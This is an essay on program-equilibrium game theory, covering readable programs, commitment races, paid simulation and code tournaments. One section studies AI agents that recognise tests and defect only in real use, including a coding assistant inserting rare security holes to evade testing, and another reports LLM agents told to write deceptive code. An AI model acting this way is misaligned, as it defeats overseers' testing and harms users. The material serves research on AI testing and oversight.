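Bill always gives up 1 when his program gives a cap unread. He may get something back if a reader in another branch treats him better because of it, or if Rose's unread choice is linked closely enough to his. If no reader in any branch responds to what his program does unread, and the players' choices are not correlated, his program should defect when unread. Two strangers who post their caps on the same morning and reason in unrelated ways are in this position.

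Having readers changes the advice only if they respond to what the program does when it is not being read. DupocBot looks only for a proof that its opponent will cooperate in the current game, so Bill loses nothing with it by defecting in his unread games. PrudentBot, however, checks what its opponent would do against "always defect", a game that may never take place. A similar program could check what its opponent would do when unread.

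The readers must also have enough to withhold and a high enough chance of withholding it. When *p* is 0.9 in the two-branch game, defecting at the machines is still Bill's best choice, even though Rose's program can detect that his would defect there and can take his whole share of the $1,000.

If Bill doesn't know who will read his program or what they will look for, he might prefer to play it safe. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a companion to the essay on the two-branch game, suggests that programs could fall back on a safe default action when they can't establish that they understand each other. Defecting is safe in that it never leads to −1. But readers can respond to the default action too, since it is part of the program's text, which is how two trusting programs can earn more than two cautious ones.

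### Tests that a program can recognise

If Rose can test Bill's program but can't read its code, a program that recognises her tests can pass them all and still defect in the real game. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the engine to a cleaner mode. Computer viruses similarly try to tell real targets from decoys set up by antivirus companies, which respond by making more convincing decoys.

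A test can deter a program that can't tell whether it is being tested. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that manages a user's money. The agent's payoff is 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation, and if it steals there, it never gets the real money and its payoff is 0. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to steal with the same probability *d* in both.

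1. It passes the test with probability 1 − *d*.
2. If it passes, it expects (1 − *d*) + 3*d*, or 1 + 2*d*, from the real money.
3. Overall it expects (1 − *d*)(1 + 2*d*), which is highest when *d* is 1/4. Its payoff is then 9/8.

An agent that could tell the difference would invest in the simulation, steal the real money and get 3.

A second test would stop the stealing. Kovařík and colleagues give a general formula for the best probability of defecting when an agent must pass *N* tests. It implies that the agent should never defect if behaving well in real use is worth at least 1/(*N* + 1) of what defecting is worth. For the agent with the money, behaving well is worth a third as much as stealing, so two tests are enough. One test would be enough in the caps game if Rose played only with a program that had passed it, and then gave her cap. Bill's program would get 2 for cooperating and 3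 for defecting, so cooperating would be worth two thirds as much as defecting, which is more than the half that one test requires.

Tests are less effective against an agent that gains nothing by behaving well. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI coding assistant that gets a payoff only from putting security holes in the code it writes. It faces 1,000 tests and then, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. Its best strategy is to defect at random on about one task in a thousand, which gives it about a 37 percent chance of passing every test. If it passes, it inserts only about ten security holes in the real tasks, because a strategy of defecting more often would have made it more likely to fail the tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls this deterrence the disciplining effect of simulation.

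*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a person who wants to delegate a task to an AI system whose aims may conflict with their own, and who can hide from the system whether a task is real or a test. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), the person can get as close as they like to certainty of catching or restraining such a system by running more tests. If they can't commit in advance to how they will use the results, testing helps only when the system can't tell a test from a real task.

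Most programs will get occasional clues about whether they are in a test or in real use. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of which one it is in, and otherwise sees nothing informative. If real use often contains such a sign, the agent can behave well until it sees one and then defect. It passes every test, so adding more tests doesn't help. If tests usually contain a sign instead, its absence suggests real use, so the agent may defect when it sees none, but some tests will also lack a sign and can catch it. Realistic tests are therefore not enough if real use contains something that no test can imitate.

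Current AI models can often recognise a test when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three major developers did better than that developer's older ones.

It is less clear whether models act on what they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions. In another, adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models.

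Testers can also make tests harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, kept the opening and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in real use. Its rates of misbehaviour in the test were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but for one kind of misbehaviour the test rate was 21 times too low. The researchers attribute that error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such differences can mislead a tester even when the model doesn't notice them.

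## Whether being readable invites exploitation

An opponent who reads a program can learn how it will act and may use that against it. The easiest program to exploit is "always cooperate". If Bill runs it, anyone who reads it learns that they can keep their own cap and still get his, which gives them 3 and him −1.

Yet being readable doesn't always hurt even this program. It depends on what Rose's program does with a reading and without one.

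| Rose's program | Bill's payoff from "always cooperate" if her program reads his | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | −1 |
| "Always defect" | −1 | −1 |
| The trusting program | −1 | 2 |

FairBot needs to read Bill's code to prove that his program will cooperate, and "always defect" takes his cap without reading the code. Only the trusting program, which cooperates unless it reads code it doesn't recognize, treats Bill worse because it has read his code.

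### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot gets 2 from an unconditional cooperator when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra 1. It cooperates only if it finds both of these:

1. a proof that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot;
2. a proof that the opponent would defect against "always defect".

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable.

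The second search needs slightly stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against "always defect" because it finds no proof of cooperation. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic never proves a contradiction, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption as an axiom in the second search. Without it, two PrudentBots would not cooperate.

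PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent would act in a game that PrudentBot isn't playing. Suppose a program's choice depends only on what it can prove about how the opponent will treat it, and that it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, just as "always cooperate" does, so the program can't distinguish between them and must cooperate with both.

Some people will feel that Bill shouldn't exploit a trusting opponent. Barasz and colleagues reply that this feeling comes from imagining the opponent as a person. They describe someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus. They add that the answer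 would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

One reason for Bill to prefer FairBot is that other players may read his program too. Kindness is not a reason, since the payoffs already include any concern he has for his opponent. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two programs of this proof-searching type act differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. Suppose a few players submit "protectors", which cooperate with FairBot but defect against any program that would exploit an unconditional cooperator. PrudentBot gets 1 more than FairBot from each unconditional cooperator and 2 less from each protector, so it does better than FairBot only if it meets more than twice as many unconditional cooperators as protectors.

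Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs that punish others for odd reasons to arise naturally. One of their examples cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with "always defect". Protecting the gullible is less odd, though, and people often avoid someone they have seen cheat others.

A conditional program can also be exploited if its test is crude. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalls a tournament held in about 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's text for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway. Anyone who reads such a test can see which words to include. FairBot's test is harmless to publish because an opponent can pass it only by cooperating.

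### When being read is an advantage

When only Rose could read the other player's program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bill gained nothing, because her best move was to defect whatever his program did. Being readable can help him a great deal in *Chicken*, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Bill's payoff is listed first.

| | Rose swerves | Rose dares |
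|---|---|---|
| **Bill swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bill dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best to dare if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other dares. If neither can read the other, there is one equilibrium in which each dares half the time and gets 2 on average. There are also two pure equilibria, in which one dares and the other swerves.

Suppose that Rose reads Bill's program before choosing, and then makes her best response. If he has submitted "always dare", she swerves, because swerving gets her 1 and daring gets her 0. Bill gets 4, and Rose would have been better off if she couldn't read his program, or if he had thought she couldn't.

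In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Rose loses nothing by defecting against a defector, so this is what Schelling called a warning. But in the other game, daring against a darer lowers her payoff by 1, so it is a threat, and a player who simply chooses the best reply to whatever she reads won't carry it out.

### Racing to commit first

Bill's advantage depends on Rose not having already committed. If both have submitted "always dare", both get 0, so each wants to commit first.

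Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a danger for players he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such players will threaten anyone likely to give in and will themselves give in to a credible threat, so when two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

Who commits "first" depends on what each player had learned about the other when it committed, not necessarily on clock time. A player who decides only after working out what Rose has committed to will adapt to her. He would have done better to commit before thinking about her at all, so players in this race gain by committing while they still know very little.

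Suppose Bill and Rose can each either commit to daring straight away, without seeing whether the other has committed, or wait. A player who waits sees whether the other has committed and, if so, swerves. If both wait, they play ordinary Chicken and get 2 each on average.

| | Rose commits | Rose waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill commits** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Bill waits** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Chicken. Bill should commit if he thinks the chance that Rose will commit is below two thirds. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits two thirds of the time, so both commit and crash four times in nine. Each gets about 1.33 on average, so the opportunity to commit early makes both worse off.

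Even well-intentioned commitments can lead to conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. Because they use different standard formulas for a fair division, each later finds the other demanding more than it considers fair, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may make even intelligent systems do so before they are wise enough to foresee this. He answers the objection that people seldom carry out devastating threats by saying that a program can bind itself far more easily than a person can, just by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

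### Refusing to reward a commitment

Rose gains from "always dare" only if Bill's program swerves against it. Suppose his program swerves against a copy of itself and sometimes dares against any other program. If Rose submits a copy, she gets 3. Her payoff from "always dare" depends on how often Bill's program dares in return.

| How often Bill's program dares against an unfamiliar program | Rose's payoff from "always dare" | Bill's payoff if she submits it | Payoff to each if two such programs fail to recognise each other |
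|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 time in 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.63 |
| 1 time in 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daring slightly more than one time in four is enough to make "always dare" a bad choice for Rose. It also does little harm if she submits "always dare" anyway, or if she meant well and wrote her program differently. Daring every time would deter her just as surely, but any misunderstanding would then end in a crash.

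Refusing to swerve works only against players who can still respond to the refusal. If Rose committed to going straight before she could learn anything about Bill's program, his refusal can't change what she does and only lowers both their payoffs. A player who expects to meet many opponents like Rose may do better to swerve.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to players who honestly disagree about what is fair. Rose's and Bill's programs can read each other and are settling four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma at once. Cooperating throughout would give each player a total of 12, and defecting throughout would give each 8. Rose's program offers to cooperate in three rounds if Bill's cooperates in all four, which would give him 9 and her 14. Bill would get 1 more by accepting than if both defected throughout,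 but Yudkowsky thinks he should refuse, because otherwise everyone who reads his program will make him the same offer.

Now suppose Rose sincerely believes the fair totals are 11 for Bill and 13 for her. If he accepts those, he gives others a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. But he can safely accept 10 for himself and 11 for her. She then gets less than the 12 she would have had by sharing his view, so she has gained nothing by disagreeing. Rose can likewise accept, because Bill gets less than the 11 she considers fair for him. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in a fair one.

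Together they get 21 instead of 24 because neither rewards the other's claims. If neither had compromised, they would have got only 16. One commenter on the post suggests giving each player what the *other* considers fair for them, here 11 for Bill and 12 for Rose. Both would prefer this to 10 and 11. But Rose would then get 12 however little she thought Bill deserved, so she could lower his share without reducing her own. The small penalty in Yudkowsky's version prevents that.

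Another approach is to make clashes less destructive without changing the demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before either can see the other's commitment. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, they could agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting a real one.

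But making clashes less harmful can encourage parties to demand more. Suppose a crash in Chicken gives each driver 0.5 instead of 0. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, they now dare two thirds of the time instead of half, and their average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.67. DiGiovanni therefore expects a party to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the others to demand more. This holds if each party makes the same demands it would have made had the other refused to take part. He also notes that an earlier algorithm for reaching such agreements needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

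### Paying to simulate the other player

Reading an opponent usually takes effort. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then plays the best response. The other player can't tell whether it is being simulated.

The main example is a trust game. Rose has $100,000 and can hand it to an AI assistant that Bill's company runs. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bill each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 and Bill gains $150,000. If she keeps her money, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she keeps it, because Bill would have the assistant defect.

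Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant. In equilibrium, she sometimes simulates it and sometimes trusts it blindly. If she always simulated it, Bill would always have it cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, he would have it defect.

1. If Rose trusts blindly with probability *t* and otherwise simulates, Bill gets 150,000*t* from defecting, since she walks away whenever she catches him. He gets 25,000 from cooperating. The two are equal when *t* is 1/6, so she simulates five times in six.
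2. If the assistant defects with probability *d*, simulating saves Rose 100,000*d* on average. This equals the fee when *d* is 0.07, so the assistant defects 7 percent of the time.
3. Rose then gains $16,250 on average and Bill gains $25,000.

Both do much better than they would without simulation. A lower fee makes the assistant defect less. It doesn't make Rose simulate more often, because her rate depends only on Bill's payoffs.

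| Fee | How often Rose simulates | How often the assistant defects | Rose's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5/6 | 1% | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 5/6 | 7% | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 5/6 | 15% | $6,250 |

Above $20,000, this equilibrium disappears. In a second equilibrium, which exists at any positive fee, Bill has the assistant defect and Rose walks away without simulating.

The result applies well beyond this example. Suppose that if Bill committed to some action and Rose responded to it, both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Then, barring certain ties in Rose's payoffs, a low enough fee creates an equilibrium with simulation that both prefer. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because Rose would defect if Bill committed to cooperating.

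In other games, simulation can harm one or both players.

Simulation can harm the player being simulated. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as when one player tries to guess the other's number, simulation can only help the simulator.

*It can harm the simulator.* In the game below, Rose chooses a row and Bill a column, and her payoff comes first.

| | Bill goes left | Bill goes right |
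|---|---|---|
| **Rose goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Rose goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bill does better by going left whatever Rose does, so she goes down and gets 2. But if she is going to simulate him, he can go right, knowing that she will respond by going up. He then gets 2 instead of 1, and she gets 1 instead of 2. This is an equilibrium even when simulation is free and optional. Similarly, in Chicken, if someone paid Rose to simulate, she would always do so, and the only equilibria left would be those in which Bill dares and she swerves.

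*Simulation can harm both players.* Suppose Rose invites Bill to join a business that would earn each of them 100. Bill would keep the money in an account protected by a random four-letter password. If Rose can't simulate him, she would almost certainly guess wrong and go to prison, so she doesn't try, and Bill joins. If she could easily simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money. Bill foresees this and declines, so neither earns the 100.

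The password is vulnerable because the simulation predicts even Bill's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulation that reveals only the probabilities of those choices. The password would be safe from this kind of simulation, since learning that all passwords are equally likely doesn't help Rose guess Bill's.

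But this kind of simulation no longer helps in the trust game. In their version, cooperation gives Rose and Bill $20,000 each, defection costs Rose $100,000 and gives Bill $100,000, and simulating costs Rose $2,000. Bill can set the assistant to cooperate only 83.5 percent of the time. Once Rose has paid for the simulation, trusting the assistant is still slightly better than walking away, because she can expect to gain about $200 before the fee. That doesn't cover the fee, so she won't pay for the simulation, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

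Rose does better if she can also choose to trust the assistant partially without it knowing. Under partial trust, cooperation gives Rose and Bill $10,000 each, while defection costs Rose only $25,000 and gives Bill the same amount. If the assistant cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, Rose prefers partial trust to full trust, and Bill earns less. Bill therefore keeps the cooperation rate slightly above that level, so Rose earns nearly $6,000 on average when she trusts the assistant fully, which is enough to make the fee worth paying.

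### Choosing what to reveal

Bill would have liked Rose to be able to verify that he would cooperate without learning his password. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who can decide what to disclose based on what the other player has committed to.

In their example, country A offers country B a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if B refuses. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong. If A thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, which a strong B rejects. B could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. A would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the other place, so it won't attack while it has to guess. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war they could have avoided.

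The solution is for each country to submit a device, which could be a program, that follows these rules:

1. Disclose private information to the other player only if they have submitted the agreed device.
2. If everyone has submitted it, take the agreed actions, which can depend on the information disclosed.
3. If someone has submitted a different device, disclose nothing to them and hold their payoff as low as possible.

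A's device would commit A to offering a share that reflects B's true strength and to leaving B's weak point alone. B would admit inspectors only after reading that commitment, so by the time A learned where the weak point was, A could no longer attack it. If A submitted any other device, B would refuse the inspectors and A would learn nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games, allowing players to coordinate using a shared random signal. The possible equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and give each player, whatever their private information, at least what they could expect if the others punished them and withheld their own information. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that no player could gain by lying about their information. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need this condition because they assume that players can withhold information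 but can't falsify it.

Since the agreed device recognises only itself, it is as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's grounded program to simulate the other players' programs and check both what they disclose and how they act. With a small probability ε, the adapted program discloses and cooperates without checking, which keeps the simulations from running forever but makes it slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.01, a player who switches to another program can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

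The program's text may also contain the private information itself, so someone who reads the code to learn when it will disclose B's weak point might find the weak point there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module that others can read without seeing the rest. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other in full and report back only the actions and disclosures that their programs allow. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's program had refused to disclose, the environment would delete its contents.

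## Whether programs can be read and trusted in practice

A sealed environment where programs read each other helps only if the programs inside it are the ones that will later act. The theory of program games takes this for granted, along with two other assumptions. For Rose to rely on what she reads:

1. the code Bill shows her must be the code that runs;
2. Bill must be unable to change it after she has read it;
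3. she must be able to work out what it will do.

### Showing one program and running another

Bill could show Rose DupocBot but run "always defect", and she couldn't detect this from the text she reads. People lie about their programs even when little is at stake. Before a 2013 tournament for readable programs, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with "always cooperate". According to another participant, the entrant actually submitted a program that defected only against those opponents.

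One solution is to have a third party whom both players trust run both programs. Tournament organisers do this when they collect the programs, give each one the other's text, and run them. But such a third party may make the programs unnecessary. A friend who could run both programs for Bill and Rose could instead collect both caps and swap them only if both arrive. Readable programs are more useful when the third party can run code but can't take charge of what the players are exchanging.

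Alternatively, Bill and Rose could build one machine together and give it control of both caps. Each could watch every step of the construction, so neither would need proof of what the other's old machine is running. They would still have to understand the new machine well enough to notice a hidden instruction. Whoever hands over a cap first also takes a risk. Schelling's method of trading in small steps would reduce that risk if the caps could be divided.

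Even an honest exchange of text can go wrong if the reader and the machine interpret the text differently. In a 2020 contest, eight players built their programs from a shared template, and the programs recognised each other by comparing the code they had in common. A player called Multicore put an unusual character inside a comment, which is text that the computer skips when it runs a program. The template's check treated the character as the start of a new line, but the Python interpreter did not. The check therefore counted code that Python skipped as part of the comment, and Multicore's program passed as a member without having to behave like one.

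### Changing the program afterwards

Bill can also show the right program and replace it later. If the program fetches further instructions from elsewhere, he can change what it does without editing the file. Both tournaments described below ruled out such fetching, one by banning all input and output and the other by banning access to files and the internet. The program also doesn't commit Bill to anything if he can overrule it and keep his cap.

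Preventing owners from changing their programs also prevents them from repairing mistakes. One program in the 2013 tournament crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used the language's standard command for running code, because its author had misunderstood how that command would work in the contest. He discovered the mistake after the results came out. If the rules had let him fix it, they would also have let him switch to defecting. Bill and Rose could allow repairs safely only if each had time to read the other's new version and respond before it took effect.

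### Working out what the code does

Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it will cooperate. But Rose only needs to understand Bill's program, not every possible one, and Bill can write his so that she can follow it. He has good reason to, because DupocBot defects against any program it can't analyze, so obfuscating his code won't trick it into cooperating.

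Even a short program can be hard to predict. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when it meets DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues use a symmetry argument to settle the question for their proof system when both programs have equal search limits.

1. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. The same swap turns any proof in the system into another proof of the same length.
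2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot will defect. Each statement is the other with the words swapped, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate. The system proves only true statements, so this can't happen.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

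Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results with Lean, software that verifies proofs step by step. They refuted one of the examples that Critch, Dennis and Russell had published. If specialists can be wrong about programs a few lines long, ordinary readers will need help. Bill could supply a proof about his own program, so that Rose only has to check the proof. A commenter on the 2013 tournament suggested a version of this in which the organiser would check the proofs.

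### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen organised the 2013 tournament on LessWrong. Entrants wrote programs in Scheme, and each program played one round against every other. In each round, a program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. Mennen ran all the programs and accepted no changes after the deadline, so the contest mainly tested whether programs could analyse one another's code.

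*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random, and the winner, Margaret Sy's program, usually defected. The ranking is weak evidence against reading code, because luck played a large part in it. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, and the order changed when a commenter ran the tournament another hundred times.

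| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with "always cooperate"; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Copied opponents that passed a further check; in the official run it always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random about 80 percent of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Cooperated at random half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
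| rpglover64 | Cooperated at random half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three entrants | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched the opponent's text for certain words | 20 | 24.2 |

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a paper on strategies written in ordinary language, concludes from the official ranking that analysing programs was too fragile to be useful. The reruns weaken that conclusion, since the two programs with the highest averages both examined their opponents. But their analysis rarely led them to cooperate. In the official run, Quinn's program defected against everyone except the three unconditional cooperators, and selbram's program defected against everyone. selbram had expected more opponents to simulate and copy, which would have led to more mutual cooperation.

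Defecting did well because many of the other programs failed to punish it. A commenter found that, of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's, all but two would always have cooperated with a plain defector. The orthodox advice is to defect against such opponents, whether or not they can read one's code.

The word-searching program came last. By the same commenter's account, it cooperated with selbram's program because that program's text contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a plain defector, whose text contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". So searching the text didn't protect it from either program. Oesterheld remembers a contest whose winner got past such searches by including the right words, but he may have been thinking of another contest, since the 2013 winner moved at random.

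Random programs benefited from one weakness of simulation. A program may cooperate in a single test run and then defect in the real round, as in the trust game.

The prize also gave entrants a reason to lower their rivals' scores, since they were competing for first place. This is not quite the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one's own payoff matters. Quinn's program waited nine seconds so that opponents simulating it would run out of time. Those that did got 0 instead of the 1 they would have got from mutual defection, while Quinn's score stayed the same.

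A successor tournament in 2014 had programs simulate each other safely instead of reading each other's source code. Eleven programs entered and played repeated games. The two joint winners simulated each opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

### A tournament with a 240-character limit

Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes a later contest on a prediction market. Programs received each other's JavaScript code and could run it. Each pair played between 1 and 100 games, and the organiser averaged the points over the length of the match. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other player 0.

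Even volunteers who had chosen to write code had trouble following simple rules. Of 62 submissions, only 42 were valid. The organiser removed eight before the start, mostly for changing variables outside their own code, and twelve during play, mostly for syntax errors.

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator (winner) | 85 |
| Benjamin Cosman's program, with responses prepared for particular opponents | 80 |
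| Tit for tat | 66 |
| Average of all programs | 59.5 |
| Always defect | 57 |
| Cooperate if the opponent's text contains "r = 1" | 55 |
| Cooperate with copies and with any text that lacks the word "Math" | 48 |
| Always cooperate | 42 |

Each of the 42 programs would have scored 84 if all of them had always cooperated. Only the winner, Multicore's program, scored higher than that. On every turn, it simulated what its opponent would do now and over the next two turns if it defected twice. It played tit for tat if the opponent would cooperate now and then punish both defections, and otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited unconditional cooperators and cooperated with opponents that retaliate, much as PrudentBot does.

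The two text-matching programs did worse than "always defect". The instruction to cooperate is "r = 1", but a defector can put that text in a comment, where it has no effect. The test for "Math" was meant to catch programs that move at random, but it let plain defectors through.

Some entries tried to behave differently when an opponent was simulating them. They could detect the simulation because the organiser's function for running code left traces, such as its own name. Multicore avoided detection by writing a simulator, within the 240-character limit, that reproduced the conditions of the real game. Testers do the same when they make a test resemble real use.

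Both the simulator and most of its opponents could rely on the history of earlier games, so the result is only weak evidence about a single round. Four entries were written to cooperate only with particular opponents, including Multicore's program, which gained from this. He says he didn't arrange it, and that the top five would have finished in the same order without it.

### Language models that read and write programs

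Language models can read a program without running it or searching for a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability by asking models whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They then removed the comments and disguised the class names, and finally replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string.

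| Model | Original code | Class names disguised | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best models were therefore wrong about one program in seven, and made more mistakes about programs that use randomness. The cautious program, which defects when it can't read its opponent, could tolerate misleading readings up to 40 percent of the time. But nobody wrote these 239 strategies to fool a reader, and replacing the names leaves the structure of the code intact. A player who wants Rose's cap would search for the program that her model is most likely to misjudge.

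The question is also narrower than the one Rose needs to answer. PrudentBot would count as uncooperative in this test because it defects against unconditional cooperators, although it cooperates with its own copies. A program that cooperates with "always cooperate" and defects against every other program would count as cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the Kimi K2 model write programs. Two agents played ten stages, and in each stage each submitted a Python program that played ten rounds for it. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also read each other while playing. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

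The researchers told one group of agents only to maximise their score, and a second to do so cooperatively and without deception. They told a third to mislead opponents where that would help, and to hide any deception from readers of the code. Each pairing played ten times.

All three kinds of agents generally scored highest against the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. These results are average payoffs, so they don't directly show how often the programs cooperated.

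Another model, GPT-4o, classified the purpose of each program. Only the agents instructed to deceive wrote many programs that it classed as feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead. If these classifications are right, a model can follow an instruction to write deceptive code. There is little evidence here that agents pursuing only a high score will do so unprompted, though those agents did often try to exploit weaknesses they found.

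The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves, so any cooperation may have come more from repetition than from readable code. When the researchers used the payoffs to simulate evolution, populations in the Coin Game moved towards agents that only maximised their score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. By contrast, the simulated populations of eight fixed programs nearly always reached full cooperation once transparency was high enough.

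*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using a language model as an approximate interpreter of an opponent's program. An approximate interpreter avoids DupocBot's long searches, but it lacks DupocBot's guarantee of never cooperating with a defector.

### Strategies written in prose

Players may not need to write code if a language model interprets their strategies. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, players submit a few paragraphs describing how they will behave. One strategy acts as dictator and divides a fixed sum between itself and a recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both strategies and decides the split on the dictator's behalf. Every strategy also appears as a recipient, and utility is the logarithm of the share received.

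Suppose the sum is 100 and each player either splits it evenly or keeps 99. Over two rounds with the roles reversed, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Rose splits evenly | Rose keeps 99 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill splits evenly** | 7.8, 7.8 | 3.9, 8.5 |
| **Bill keeps 99** | 8.5, 3.9 | 4.6, 4.6 |

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* argues that contests between programs proved unworkable because a program has to be complex to analyse others, and that complexity makes it hard for others to analyse. In prose, a condition such as "I share equally with anyone who would share equally with me" takes only one sentence. The post argues that two strategies with similar conditions will recognise each other and cooperate. CliqueBots cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so two that differ by a single space will not cooperate.

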